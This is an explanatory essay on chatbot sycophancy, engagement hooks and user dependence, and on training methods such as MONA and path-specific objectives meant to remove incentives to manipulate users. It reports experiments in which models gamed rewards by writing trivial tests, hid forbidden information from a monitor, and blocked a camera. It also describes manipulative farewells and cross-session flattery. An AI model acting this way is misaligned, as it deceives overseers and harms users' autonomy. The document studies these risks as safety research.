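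The same team followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some had twelve conversations about personal dilemmas with one of the three chatbots, and a control group had none. By the end, the sycophantic chatbot's users were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. The gap between the two preferences was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among the neutral chatbot's users, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The sycophantic chatbot's users were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people.

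This is closer to dependence, because it concerns how willing people are to do without the system. But it is a small shift in stated preference, and the researchers chose dilemmas where agreement was likely to be harmful. Participants also followed a fixed schedule, so the study can't show whether sycophancy would have made them return more often.

It is also unclear whether the effect builds up with use. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports another analysis of a three-week sycophancy study, this time of how people used chatbots for subjective personal questions. Such use rose significantly across sessions with a sycophantic chatbot (a correlation of 0.62) but not with a balanced one (0.40). However, a direct comparison found no significant difference between the two trends (p = 0.99), so these results don't show that sycophancy caused the increase.

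### Ratings in real conversations

Anthropic has studied the ratings that people give unprompted. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, from one week of December 2025, for signs that a chat could disempower the user. The risks were that the user would come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgment, or hand over a decision that ought to reflect their own values. Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

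The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. The pattern held across subject areas, so it wasn't just the result of people rating relationship advice more kindly than code.

The share of thumbs-up fell well below average when the transcript showed, often through expressed regret, that a user had acted against their own values, but it stayed above average when the transcript showed that a user had adopted a false belief. This fits the idea that raters can penalize only the harm they have noticed by the time they rate. Someone who sends a breakup message written by the chatbot and regrets it an hour later can come back and press thumbs-down, but someone who slowly stops writing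 their own messages has no similar moment of regret. Asking people again after they have seen the results, known as hindsight feedback, would catch some of these cases by lengthening the horizon.

This evidence about dependence has gaps. Users choose whether to leave a rating, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also don't count losing a skill as disempowering in itself. They treat dependence as a factor that raises the risk of disempowerment, separate from the three kinds of disempowerment whose ratings they compare. Their figures might therefore leave out a student who never learns fractions.

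Companies rarely train directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They commonly use a preference model, which learns from human judgments to predict which reply people would prefer, and then scores new replies. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering answer, generated 32 replies to each, and checked which replies the model scored highest. Choosing replies by score didn't change the share of disempowering ones much, so on these artificial prompts the model neither showed the tilt found in users' own ratings nor corrected for it.

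The choice of rater also matters. Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn only the tricks that work on raters in general. When the user is the rater, it can learn from the conversation what that person likes to hear. The study assistant could flatter the 2 students in 100 because those students also gave the ratings.

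### Liking and wanting

People give these ratings at a particular point in their experience with a chatbot, and their opinions change with use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,028 adults in Britain who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person got one of five versions of the same model, ranging from cold and formal to what the researchers call relationship-seeking, which meant warm, humorous, interested in the user and inclined to share "feelings" of its own.

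The researchers made the versions with a steering vector, an adjustment to the model's internal activity that strengthens or weakens a trait by a chosen amount. They wanted to separate liking, the pleasure people take in an experience, from wanting, the urge to continue or repeat it. The two normally occur together, but in addiction people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

At the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people came to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the cold ones more engaging. First-session ratings would therefore exaggerate how much people prefer a relationship-seeking chatbot, though people would still rate it higher in later sessions.

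Wanting changed in the opposite direction. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when conversations ended. Users of the relationship-seeking versions averaged 6 points higher. Sadness rose over the month for everyone, but slightly faster for these users, and much of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Users of the relationship-seeking versions also ended the month about 6 points more interested in AI companionship, but no better off in emotional or social health.

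Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their liking and wanting changed over time. Both rose for 45 percent. For 23 percent, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence forming. Relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot produced about one more case of this pattern for every 23 people than cold versions did, a difference of roughly 4 percentage points. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from a one-sided test for an increase (p = 0.025). Most people who showed the pattern would probably have shown it with a cold chatbot too.

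The trial did not measure voluntary return, since all participants followed a schedule. But it suggests why ratings and retention could diverge over time. Ratings mostly measure liking, while people can return because of wanting, even without liking. A developer who used only early ratings would choose the warm version because people liked it, and would also get whatever extra wanting came with it.

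It may help to change the rating question so that it asks only whether a reply was helpful. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial found the warm versions of the chatbot more engaging but no more helpful, and that judgment held steady all month, so ratings of helpfulness alone would not have rewarded warmth. They would still reward agreement, however, because participants in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues rated conversations with the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful.

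The two trials also conflict on whether people feel more understood by a chatbot over time. This feeling rose slightly over three weeks in Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic and neutral groups but fell over four weeks in all of Kirk and colleagues' groups. The trials used different models, topics and questions, so it isn't yet clear which pattern is typical.

### Tactics that pay within one conversation

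Some engagement tactics work before the user leaves, so they don't depend on a return visit. For example, a companion app can answer a goodbye with something that makes leaving harder. Doing so takes advantage of how often people follow human manners with machines. At the end of Kirk and colleagues' trial, 44 percent of participants spent extra time on an optional farewell to their chatbot.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested such replies in an experiment and found that they raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Messages that hinted at something the user would miss made people curious, and they asked follow-up questions. Other messages worked partly by making people angry. Most people leave after saying goodbye, so a large multiple can still be a small number of messages, and many of the extra ones were brief attempts to correct the chatbot.

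Whether training would favor these farewells depends on how success is measured. Under Chai's label for whether the user kept talking, an angry reply to a manipulative farewell counts as a success, even though the label covers only the user's next message. Thumbs-up ratings would probably work better against the coercive farewells, which participants found uncomfortable, but might do little against those that arouse curiosity, which people may not mind.

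A teaser ending also relies on curiosity. After explaining how to subtract fractions, the study assistant might add that there's one trick most students never learn and ask whether the user wants to hear it. In March 2026, OpenAI said it was reducing these endings in ChatGPT.

Suppose a complete explanation gets a rating of 0.8 and ends the conversation. A teaser, which holds part of the explanation back, gets 0.75, and if the student asks for the rest, the next reply gets 0.8. Training that credits each reply only with its own rating favors the complete explanation. If training instead adds up the ratings across a conversation, the teaser earns more as soon as more than one student in sixteen asks for the rest (0.05 / 0.8). A company could therefore cut off all credit between conversations and still reward teasers, if it adds up ratings within each one.

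That is a possible cause, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have disclosed the actual one. Raters may have liked replies that end with an offer of more help, in which case a one-reply horizon would have produced teasers too. The model may have copied a style that is common in online writing. Or the company may have picked a version that people used more, without training having rewarded any single reply for that added use. The teasers look the same in each case. OpenAI could narrow down the cause by checking when in training they became common, but outsiders can't.

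### Where ratings and retention agree

In the two-state example, a reward for return visits favors the hook whatever the student thinks of it. A rating favors the hook only if the student likes it better than the lesson, which here means rating it above 0.8. Switching from retention to ratings therefore protects people against hooks they dislike, such as guilt trips, coercive farewells and obvious withholding of information. It also stops training from penalizing a lesson so good that the student has no reason to return.

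Ratings of single responses protect much less against agreement, flattery and warmth. People rate these highly, at least at first, and say they would come back for more. Some overlap between ratings and retention is harmless or good, since people both like and return to a product that works. That may be why more of Chai's users stayed when its chatbot avoided replies they would have wanted to replace. No experiment so far has measured people's ratings, their actual return visits and what they can do unaided together, so nobody knows how much of the overlap is dependence.

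Companies can also use both signals at once, and the result then depends on how much weight each gets. Return the hook to its original rating of 0.7, and suppose the reward for a reply is its rating plus a bonus if the student comes back. The hook is rated 0.1 lower than the lesson but raises the chance of a return by 0.08, so its expected reward is higher once the bonus exceeds 1.25. With a smaller bonus, the lesson has the higher expected reward, provided students do prefer lessons.

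In the larger trial by Liu and colleagues, most people with an assistant mainly asked it for answers. They were solving fraction problems for a study and may have had little wish to learn, but a tired student with a worksheet due tomorrow is in much the same position. If students like that rate the responses, they may prefer a bare answer to a lesson even when the answer contains no flattery.

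## Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval

If a model gives a student only the answer to a fractions problem, the student's rating that night can't reflect how this will set them back the next week, but someone who knows how people learn fractions could often predict it. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) adds such a prediction to the reward, while still giving the model no credit for what happens in later sessions.

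### From approval-directed agents to MONA

In 2014, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed" agents. Such an agent takes the action that its overseer would rate highest after thinking about it at length, rather than looking for the action most likely to achieve a goal.

Christiano expected mistakes in such a system to do limited damage. With a bored and careless overseer, it would mostly do careless work, whereas a system with a slightly wrong goal may work against its users and hide the problem. However, the agent acts well only where both it and its overseer can see that an action is good. In chess, it would pass up a brilliant move that looked like a blunder to the overseer.

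*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. It addresses reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through behavior that the designer wouldn't want. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy earns a high reward only through several steps, at least two of which are necessary but not enough alone.

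The plain hook in the two-state example resembles the multi-step kind, because it lowers tonight's rating by 0.1 and gives a net gain only if later sessions count. The flattering hook is the single-step kind.

*MONA*, a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah that accompanied the paper, distinguishes two ways in which training can make a system act with the future in mind. Training can pass later rewards back to earlier actions, which can reinforce a strategy that nobody understands. Alternatively, a person can consider an action's likely later value when deciding how much to reward it now. The MONA method uses only the second approach.

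### The objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the expected value of the discounted return, $G_t$, and myopic optimization keeps only its first term, $r_t$. MONA also keeps only the present step but splits its reward into two parts:

$$r_t^{\text{MONA}} = r_t^{I} + r_t^{A}$$

The instantaneous reward, $r_t^{I}$, measures what the response achieves now, and could be a student's rating. The approval, $r_t^{A}$, is the overseer's estimate of how much the response improves future prospects. The approval is non-myopic because the estimate can cover effects next week or next year, but the optimization is myopic because what actually happens later doesn't change the estimate.

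For this method to work, the overseer must judge how useful the response seems without checking its outcomes. Approval computed from outcomes can bring back multi-step reward hacking.

One way for overseers to make the forecast is to imagine taking over the task themselves and ask whether the response would help them finish it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this one of the safest options but also the most restrictive, since overseers can't approve a plan they couldn't carry out. Another way is to assume that the system will continue the task and judge how useful the response is likely to be. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, because people can often evaluate a plan they couldn't have produced.

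### One round of training

Applied to the study assistant, a round of MONA training would go like this:

1. A student asks for help with 5/6 − 1/3, and the assistant writes a reply.
2. The student or a paid rater rates the reply.
3. An overseer reads the conversation so far and forecasts the reply's effect on the student, such as whether they will be able to start the next worksheet alone. The overseer turns this forecast into a number without knowing whether the student came back.
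4. Training adds the two numbers and makes the reply more likely if the total is high compared with the totals for other replies.
5. If the student returns tomorrow, the assistant writes new replies, which get their own ratings and approvals. Training passes none of these back to tonight's reply.

The change to the software is small. In most of their experiments, Farquhar and colleagues let the system complete a whole task, cut the record into one-step pieces, added approval where the reward didn't already include it, and ran a standard update.

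Obtaining the forecasts is the expensive part. A company could collect them from people, train a model to predict what those people would say, or have an AI judge replies against written principles.

Much of this is already common practice. Companies train chatbots on people's ratings of single replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. David Lindner, a co-author of the paper, told Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, that this is "kind of MONA already." A follow-up post, *MONA three month later*, also describes the two as similar, and adds that MONA allows limited planning ahead.

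For the study assistant, the main difference would be that MONA overseers judge how a reply will affect the student later, whereas raters usually judge which reply is better. If overseers in practice approve of whatever they like reading, MONA has the same weaknesses as ordinary ratings, including the preference for agreement and flattery.

### What the system gains by influencing

Farquhar and colleagues state MONA's safety benefit as a theorem about "control incentives." A system has a control incentive over something if it could get more reward by controlling that thing directly. They draw the training process as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A control incentive exists where a path of arrows leads from the system's action, through the thing it could control, to a reward that counts toward that action.

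Under ordinary training, such paths run through every later situation. Tonight's reply affects the student tonight, which affects the student tomorrow and so tomorrow's rating. That rating counts toward the reward for tonight's reply. Under MONA, only tonight's rating and tonight's approval count toward that reward. The theorem is that a system trained with MONA has a control incentive over the current situation, reward and approval, but not over any later situation or reward.

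Tonight's reply can affect the student's ability to start tomorrow's worksheet, but training gives the reply no credit for that effect because it belongs to a later situation. Myopic training alone therefore creates no incentive to strengthen or weaken the student's ability. The incentive to teach has to come from the overseer's approval.

The theorem doesn't rule out two kinds of unwanted influence. The model can still earn reward by pleasing the student, because how the student feels on reading the reply is part of the current situation. It can also earn reward by impressing the overseer, for instance with a reply that looks like a lesson but doesn't teach much.

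A control incentive is also narrower than Carroll and colleagues' "incentive to influence", which includes side effects. With the flattering hook and no approval, the best one-session policy is to flatter, which makes some students dependent. Carroll and colleagues would call that an incentive to influence the user. The MONA theorem still holds, because the dependence itself adds nothing to the policy's reward.

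### The two-state user with an overseer

Suppose the overseer gives the lesson an approval of 0.2, because it will help the student work alone, and gives hooks nothing.

| Reply | Rating | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Plain hook | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Flattering hook | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Plain hook, mistaken for warmth | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 |

The lesson now beats both hooks. The approval was necessary only because of the flattering one. The overseer doesn't have to estimate the lesson's value precisely, because any approval above 0.05 would be enough.

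The last row shows what happens if the overseer mistakes the offer to do the next problem for warmth and gives the plain hook 0.4. The hook then scores higher, 1.10 to 1.00, and the result is worse than with no overseer. Occasional mistakes in both directions would largely cancel out over thousands of students, but a consistent preference for warmth would lead training to reinforce whatever triggers it.

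Approval also can't replace the short horizon. Developers sometimes score each step of a task but still train on the sum of the scores, an approach usually called process supervision. Suppose the study assistant got an extra 0.2 for every lesson but was also credited for reward from later sessions. Once six sessions counted, starting with a plain hook would be worth more than starting with a lesson (1.99 to 1.97). With no limit on sessions, always leaving hooks would be worth 3.27 and always teaching 2.00, because the assistant gets the 0.2 only while the student keeps coming back, and taught students leave sooner.

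### Experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three artificial settings. None involved users or dependence, so applying the results to a study assistant is an inference from similar incentives.

In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, each giving an input and the correct output, and another model scored them for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote a program, which earned reward for passing those tests, with a small penalty for length. The reward for tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program. Gemini was prompted to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

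Under ordinary training, the model learned to make the second step easy. When asked to sort a list, it wrote ten identical tests that used an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later in training, it settled on programs that always returned one fixed value.

MONA kept the same scoring as ordinary training, but the reward for the program no longer counted toward the tests. The model wrote more varied tests, and its programs actually sorted the list. It received less measured reward than under ordinary training but did better on held-out, high-quality tests. The pattern held across ten training runs with each method.

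The easy tests are like a plain hook, since their value lies in making a later step earn more reward. Removing that later reward doesn't fully explain why the MONA model wrote good tests, because easy tests can be correct, and a judge who looked only at correctness would have scored them just as highly. Lindner told Filan that the scoring model probably scored thorough tests somewhat higher, although its instructions didn't ask for that, and that the team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. So the result may depend on an overseer that rates easy tests, the first step of the hack, at least slightly lower than thorough ones.

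In the second setting, the model reviewed loan applications by first summarizing each one and then deciding on it from the summary alone. Ordinary training taught the model to put forbidden information in the summary without a monitor catching it, while MONA did not.

The third setting was a simple grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 per move. A camera monitored the hole and ended the game when it detected a box going in, because the designers wanted only one box there. The agent could hack the reward by pushing one box in front of the camera and then putting both into the hole. The hack took many moves, so the researchers could vary how far ahead the agent planned, from 1 move to all 50.

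To calculate approval, the researchers trained a second agent to behave as intended and computed how much reward it could expect from each position. Blocking the camera doesn't help an agent trained to deliver a single box, so blocking earned no approval. With a horizon of one move, the learning agent delivered one box and stopped. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the hack took few moves and eventually from all of them. When the researchers made the hack harder by requiring more boxes to block the camera, the agent could plan further ahead before it began to hack.

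They also added random errors to the approval. The agent then needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but it still did so without hacking over a range of horizons. Lindner put that range at roughly 5 to 15 moves and told Filan he had expected the errors to do more damage. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task but hacked less than it did with very noisy approval.

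Random errors are a mild test. Lindner agreed that a systematic bias could be more of a problem, and a consistent preference for warmth is a systematic bias.

The researchers also tested MONA on an agent that always hacked. Training with MONA removed the hacking in about as many steps as it took to teach a new agent the task. This suggests that MONA can correct an assistant that has already learned to use hooks, as well as keep a new one from discovering them.

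In the grid, blocking the camera increases the agent's reward only if the agent goes on to push in a second box, which a well-behaved agent wouldn't do. But a dependent student keeps returning to the study assistant no matter how well it behaves afterward. If the overseer used the researchers' method, it would approve each reply by the future ratings that an assistant who always teaches could expect. A dependent student would be worth 7 to that assistant and an independent one 1.6. The hook would get an approval of 1.90 and the lesson 0.80, so the hook would score higher overall, 2.60 to 1.60. Even an honest forecast of future ratings favors dependence, so for this problem the overseer has to forecast what is good for the student.

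### Choosing the step and the horizon

MONA removes credit between steps but keeps it within them, so its protection depends on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping the step safely smaller than the smallest in which the system could do unacceptable harm. Lindner advised Filan to use the longest step in which the model can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people can't recover from. Lindner would estimate that length by thinking through possible harms and testing how well overseers judge steps of different lengths.

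For a chat assistant, the natural optimization step is a single turn, which removes the extra reward for ending a reply with a teaser. But the overseer then has to predict a lot from little evidence, since two hints can look similarly good until a student tries to use them.

If the step is a whole conversation, the overseer can see whether the student worked anything out, but teasers can then earn reward again. If the step is a week, a hook left on Monday can earn reward on Wednesday within the same step, and MONA does not protect against this. The student may also become dependent during the week, before anyone scores anything.

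In the discussion under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, someone suggested a compromise for an agent that operates a computer. The overseer would see the immediate result of each action, to catch simple errors such as clicking the wrong link. For the study assistant, that result would be the student's next message. "Oh, so I multiply both by two?" is useful evidence that the reply taught something, but "Thanks, you're the best!" might lead an overseer to favor the wrong reply.

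A company can also keep the step short but count several steps. Farquhar and colleagues call this M-step myopia. In a version of the formula where M = 1 is plain MONA, the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\gamma^k r^{I}_{t+k} + r^{A}_{t+M-1}\right]$$

The training signal combines the rewards from the next M steps with the overseer's approval, which replaces everything after those steps. Unlike a discount factor alone, M-step myopia can give rewards within the M steps full or nearly full weight and give later rewards no weight.

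In the two-state example, let each step be a session and γ be 1. The overseer approves only the last session that counts, and again gives 0.2 for a lesson and nothing otherwise.

| Sessions that count (M) | Teach first | Plain hook first | Approval needed for teaching to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | None |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.23 | None |
| 3 | 1.45 | 1.46 | More than 0.39 |
| 4 | 1.53 | 1.63 | More than 4.06 |

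Optimizing over two sessions is safe but over three is not, just as without an overseer. A stronger approval could make the lesson the better choice at three sessions, but at four it would have to be about five times the largest rating, because the approval comes at the end and counts only for students who are still there and still independent. With four sessions, 12.5 percent of students meet both conditions after a first lesson and 10 percent after a first hook, so even a large approval does little to favor the lesson.

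The cutoff is also imperfect when M is above 1, because ratings beyond it can still influence a reply indirectly. Wednesday's rating may fall outside the horizon of Monday's reply but inside that of Tuesday's. It then shapes what the assistant does on Tuesday, which affects the reward Monday's reply can receive. Farquhar and colleagues call this effect hard to predict, though probably more benign than direct optimization.

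Lengthening the horizon can make a system's choice worse and then better again, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of influence that is worthwhile only at intermediate horizons. Lindner described a case to Filan in which one path gives rewards of roughly 1, −10 and 100 in turn, while another gives −1, 10 and −100. A system that looks one or three steps ahead picks the first path, and one that looks two steps ahead picks the second. Because of cases like this, the team found no assumptions they were happy with that would yield strong guarantees for the method.

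### What MONA doesn't prevent

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't solve single-step reward hacking, such as sycophancy. MONA did prevent the flattering hook in the two-state example, but only because the overseer wasn't fooled by it. That overseer could have corrected an ordinary rating in the same way.

The programming experiment also had a single-step hack. The model sometimes wrote a program that listed each test input and returned the expected output, without solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this with the penalty for long programs. They argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to notice and correct. That is plausible for a program full of special cases, but less obviously true of a bare answer, because whether it does harm depends on the student.

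Removing an incentive also doesn't forbid the behavior. If a hook and a lesson earn the same total, training favors neither, and the assistant keeps its existing habits. Those habits may include hooks, because language models are trained on a great deal of text written to keep people's attention. A hook can also win approval for an unrelated reason, such as a friendly tone, and still bring the student back. Farquhar and colleagues regard finding a hack by accident as much less dangerous than searching for one, but hooks are simple enough that an assistant could often find them by accident.

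A model can also act consistently over time without being trained to do so. Farquhar and colleagues point out that models trained only to predict the next word still write coherent paragraphs. They also warn that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character," it may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. Suppose a company trains a companion persona that is fond of the user and sad at goodbyes. The same persona is present in every session, so it can ask the user on Monday to come back and reward them for returning on Tuesday, even though training never credits what it does on one day for what happens on the other.

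The accompanying post by Farquhar and colleagues describes a more deliberate version, in which a model reasons about its own goals, which may not match the reward, and picks an action now that commits its later selves to them. They don't think this will necessarily happen, but they call it a reasonable concern.

Many assistants can save notes about a user and read them later, which would make steering across sessions even easier. Under MONA, the assistant gets no reward for a note's effect on next week's ratings, but an overseer may well approve "prefers short answers, responds well to praise" as helpful personalization. In the next session, the assistant has the note as input and can use it to flatter this student immediately. Each step is rewarded on its own, and together the steps form a strategy that spans sessions. Memory could also supply the kind of background information that Williams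 and colleagues' chatbot used to pick out susceptible users. An overseer who judges replies would therefore have to judge the notes too.

### Ngo's objections

In 2020, before MONA had its name, the researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training makes it much harder to train capable systems and has no clear safety benefit. Training is harder because overseers must predict the consequences of actions instead of just observing them.

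Ngo also argued that the difference between myopic and ordinary training is shallower than it seems. For any approval function $M(s,a)$, which scores action $a$ in situation $s$, there is a reward that makes ordinary training favor the same policy:

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation. The formula subtracts the approval the best next action will earn from each action's approval, so the results add up over time to the original approval.

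In the two-state example with γ = 1, the MONA totals of 1.0 for a lesson and 0.7 for a plain hook correspond to long-horizon rewards of 0.50 and 0.17 on average, and to 0.07 for each session with a dependent student. An assistant given ordinary training on those rewards would also learn to teach, so a long horizon isn't harmful if the reward is right. But a company would have to know that a dependent student's sessions should earn a tenth of what the student's own ratings suggest, and if it got that number wrong, training would favor the hook again. MONA's advantage here is practical, since the overseer only has to rank the replies in front of them.

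The equivalence also means that a system trained myopically may still think about the long term. If the overseer approves replies that help the student next month, the assistant gets more approval by working out what will help next month. Farquhar and colleagues don't dispute this, and their method restricts where the incentive to plan comes from while leaving the model able to plan.

Ngo also argued that tampering with its own reward is too difficult for a system to discover by accident, so a system that tampered must already have intended to, and changing the reward would come too late. That may be right for breaking into the training software, but it doesn't apply to hooks, which take no skill to discover. If an assistant ends 5 percent of its replies with a hook, training will have plenty of examples to reinforce.

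His most serious objection is that the overseer's own forecast can reintroduce manipulation. Filan put a version of his example to Lindner, in which an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time and the overseer judges each paragraph by imagining the rest of the book. If the book will contain pro-AI propaganda, an overseer who imagines it in enough detail may approve the first paragraph of a manipulative plan, either because the propaganda is persuasive or just because the book will sell.

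Lindner granted that a policy like this could be optimal under myopic training. He replied that training is unlikely to find it, because each early step would have to look better to the overseer than the honest alternative. In his team's experiments, the setup steps had tended to look odd even to someone who didn't know what they were for.

Filan answered with the example of an AI that makes chemicals and happens on one that leaves the overseer slightly drunk and pleased. If the overseer foresees being pleased and approves for that reason, each small increase in the dose earns more approval, so training gradually raises the dose. Lindner had no argument against this example but thought such cases unlikely.

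They agreed that the danger comes from an overseer who can tell that things will turn out well by some measure but can't tell why, though Lindner found it hard to think of natural examples. An overseer who doesn't foresee the later reward won't approve the setup, and one who foresees it and understands how it comes about will disapprove.

An overseer of a study assistant can fairly easily predict that a student will come back and be satisfied, but it is much harder to tell whether that is because the student is learning or because they can't start work alone. An overseer who treats satisfaction next week as a sign of success would approve behavior that brings the student back by making them dependent.

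However, Ngo's dilemma is milder here than for the systems he had in mind. He argued that if an overseer's forecasts are too crude to be manipulated, they will also be too crude for training a system that outperforms people. A study assistant doesn't need to invent strategies beyond human understanding. A teacher can judge that giving a student a worked example with one step left blank is better than giving the answer, without predicting the student's next month in detail.

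### Advice on using it

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues wrote that they "do not recommend that today's systems be trained with MONA." They expected the method to lower performance on some tasks, thought the harm from reward hacking was still limited, and advised developers to improve monitoring first. In an accompanying post, they describe MONA as designed for settings where developers don't trust their reward.

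The MONA paper allows for exceptions in which a developer might need the method sooner, to protect a very important safety property where even rare disguised failures are unacceptable and no monitor can be trusted to catch them all. User dependence is harder to monitor than most harms because it develops over weeks and may leave no trace in any single conversation. Whether it is serious enough to make even rare failures unacceptable depends on who the users are. A company might tolerate a few retention hooks in a tool for accountants but not in one for children.

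The advice applied to the systems of that time, and its authors expected it to become outdated as systems became more capable. In June 2025, Lindner told Filan that he most wanted to see a realistic demonstration next, since nobody would build a coding agent the way his team's experiments did. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) returns to the box-pushing grid to study how the overseer's approval is constructed. A demonstration for the study assistant would need real students, an overseer who never sees whether they return, and a final worksheet that the students complete alone.

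## Other ways to withhold credit for changing the user

MONA gives a reply no credit for anything that happens later, whether or not the user has changed. A narrower guard would still credit a reply for later rewards, but not for any increase in them that comes from changing the user. If the study assistant asks on Monday which textbook the class uses, it could earn credit for a better explanation on Wednesday, but it would earn nothing extra if the student returns on Wednesday because they can no longer start work alone.

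Researchers have proposed several other ways to withhold credit for changing the user, some of them for recommender systems. They worried mainly that a system might change people's opinions or tastes, or tamper with its own feedback, so their methods need some adapting to guard against dependence.

### The route from a post to a click

The arrow diagram behind MONA's theorem is called a causal influence diagram. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw one for a recommender that shows someone a series of posts and earns reward for clicks. Its core is:

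$$\text{posts} \rightarrow \text{opinion} \rightarrow \text{clicks} \qquad\qquad \text{posts} \rightarrow \text{clicks}$$

Posts affect clicks directly because people click on what interests them. They also affect clicks through opinion, because reading posts can change what interests people.

A path runs from posts through the user's opinion to clicks, so the recommender can have a control incentive over that opinion. MONA's theorem uses the same path test, which Everitt and colleagues proved. Kasirzadeh and Evans explain that the system needs both the ability to influence the opinion and a motive to do so. Posts will always have some influence on opinions, so a designer usually has to remove the motive.

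A diagram can show that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is. Whoever draws it also has to know in advance which arrows to include.

### Predicting clicks from the original opinions

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separately trained model of the user's original preferences predicts whether they would click on each post. Showing posts that the user likes still raises the recommender's reward, but changing the user's opinion no longer does. The MONA paper by Farquhar and colleagues describes this as a special case of MONA in which approval is the only reward.

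Suppose a reader clicks on 50 percent of apolitical posts and 30 percent of political ones. Seeing one political post makes the reader partisan, and partisans click on 70 percent of political posts. Three political posts then get 0.3 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.7 clicks on average, while three apolitical posts get 1.5. If the reward is instead the number of clicks predicted for the original reader, the three political posts score only 0.9, however partisan the reader becomes.

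The scheme depends on the data used to train the prediction model. If the model learned from readers whom an earlier recommender had already made partisan, it might predict that 70 percent of readers will click on a political post. Training would then favor political posts for everyone. Everitt and colleagues suggest avoiding this by training the model to predict clicks on posts offered individually.

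The diagram alone would not reveal the mistake. An earlier paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), warns that an incentive to control one thing can lead to the same decisions as an incentive to control another. Here, the posts that raise the faulty prediction are the ones that make readers partisan.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises a more general doubt. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions influenced the world differently. If posts had no effect on opinions, past users would have clicked differently, a model fitted to their clicks would make different predictions, and the recommender would learn to show different posts. So a recommender can adapt to how posts influence people even when its diagram has no arrow from opinion to reward.

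Dependence poses another problem because it can raise reward without changing any opinion. In the two-state example, the student's ratings don't depend on their state. If the assistant's reward is the sum of the ratings the original student would have given, taken over every session that takes place, always leaving hooks is still worth 3.27, compared with 1.60 for always teaching. To remove this advantage, the company would also have to predict whether the original student would have returned. With the return rate held at 0.5, always leaving hooks is worth 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.40, which is less than the 1.60 for always teaching.

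Flattery would still score higher than teaching under this correction. New students already rate the flattering hook at 0.85, so it is worth 1.70, compared with 1.60 for teaching. Restoring the original opinions doesn't help when the hook exploits those opinions.

### Counting only some of the effects

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalize the idea. The designer marks part of the world as "delicate," meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are one example. Training then counts the effects of an action except those that pass through the delicate part:

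$$\text{score}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,U \text{ after action } a,\ \text{with } Z \text{ as it would be after } \bar a\,\right]$$

Here $U$ is the total reward, $Z$ is the delicate part and $\bar a$ is a default action. The calculation scores the system's action by the total reward it would earn if the delicate part developed as it would have under the default action.

In their illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the reward calculation assumes the path is still blocked after the push, so the agent takes the long route and earns 1. This method doesn't require designers to work out a specific penalty for pushing people into rivers.

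The designer can choose the default in three ways:

- simulate how the delicate part would develop under a trusted policy
- write a rule for how it normally develops
- freeze it at its current value

For the study assistant, the delicate part would be whether the student is dependent. Whatever default value it is given, the chance of a return visit is the same after a lesson as after a plain hook. The lesson scores higher because its rating tonight is 0.8 and the hook's is 0.7, and later sessions can't reverse this. Benefits that don't pass through dependence, such as knowing the right textbook, still count.

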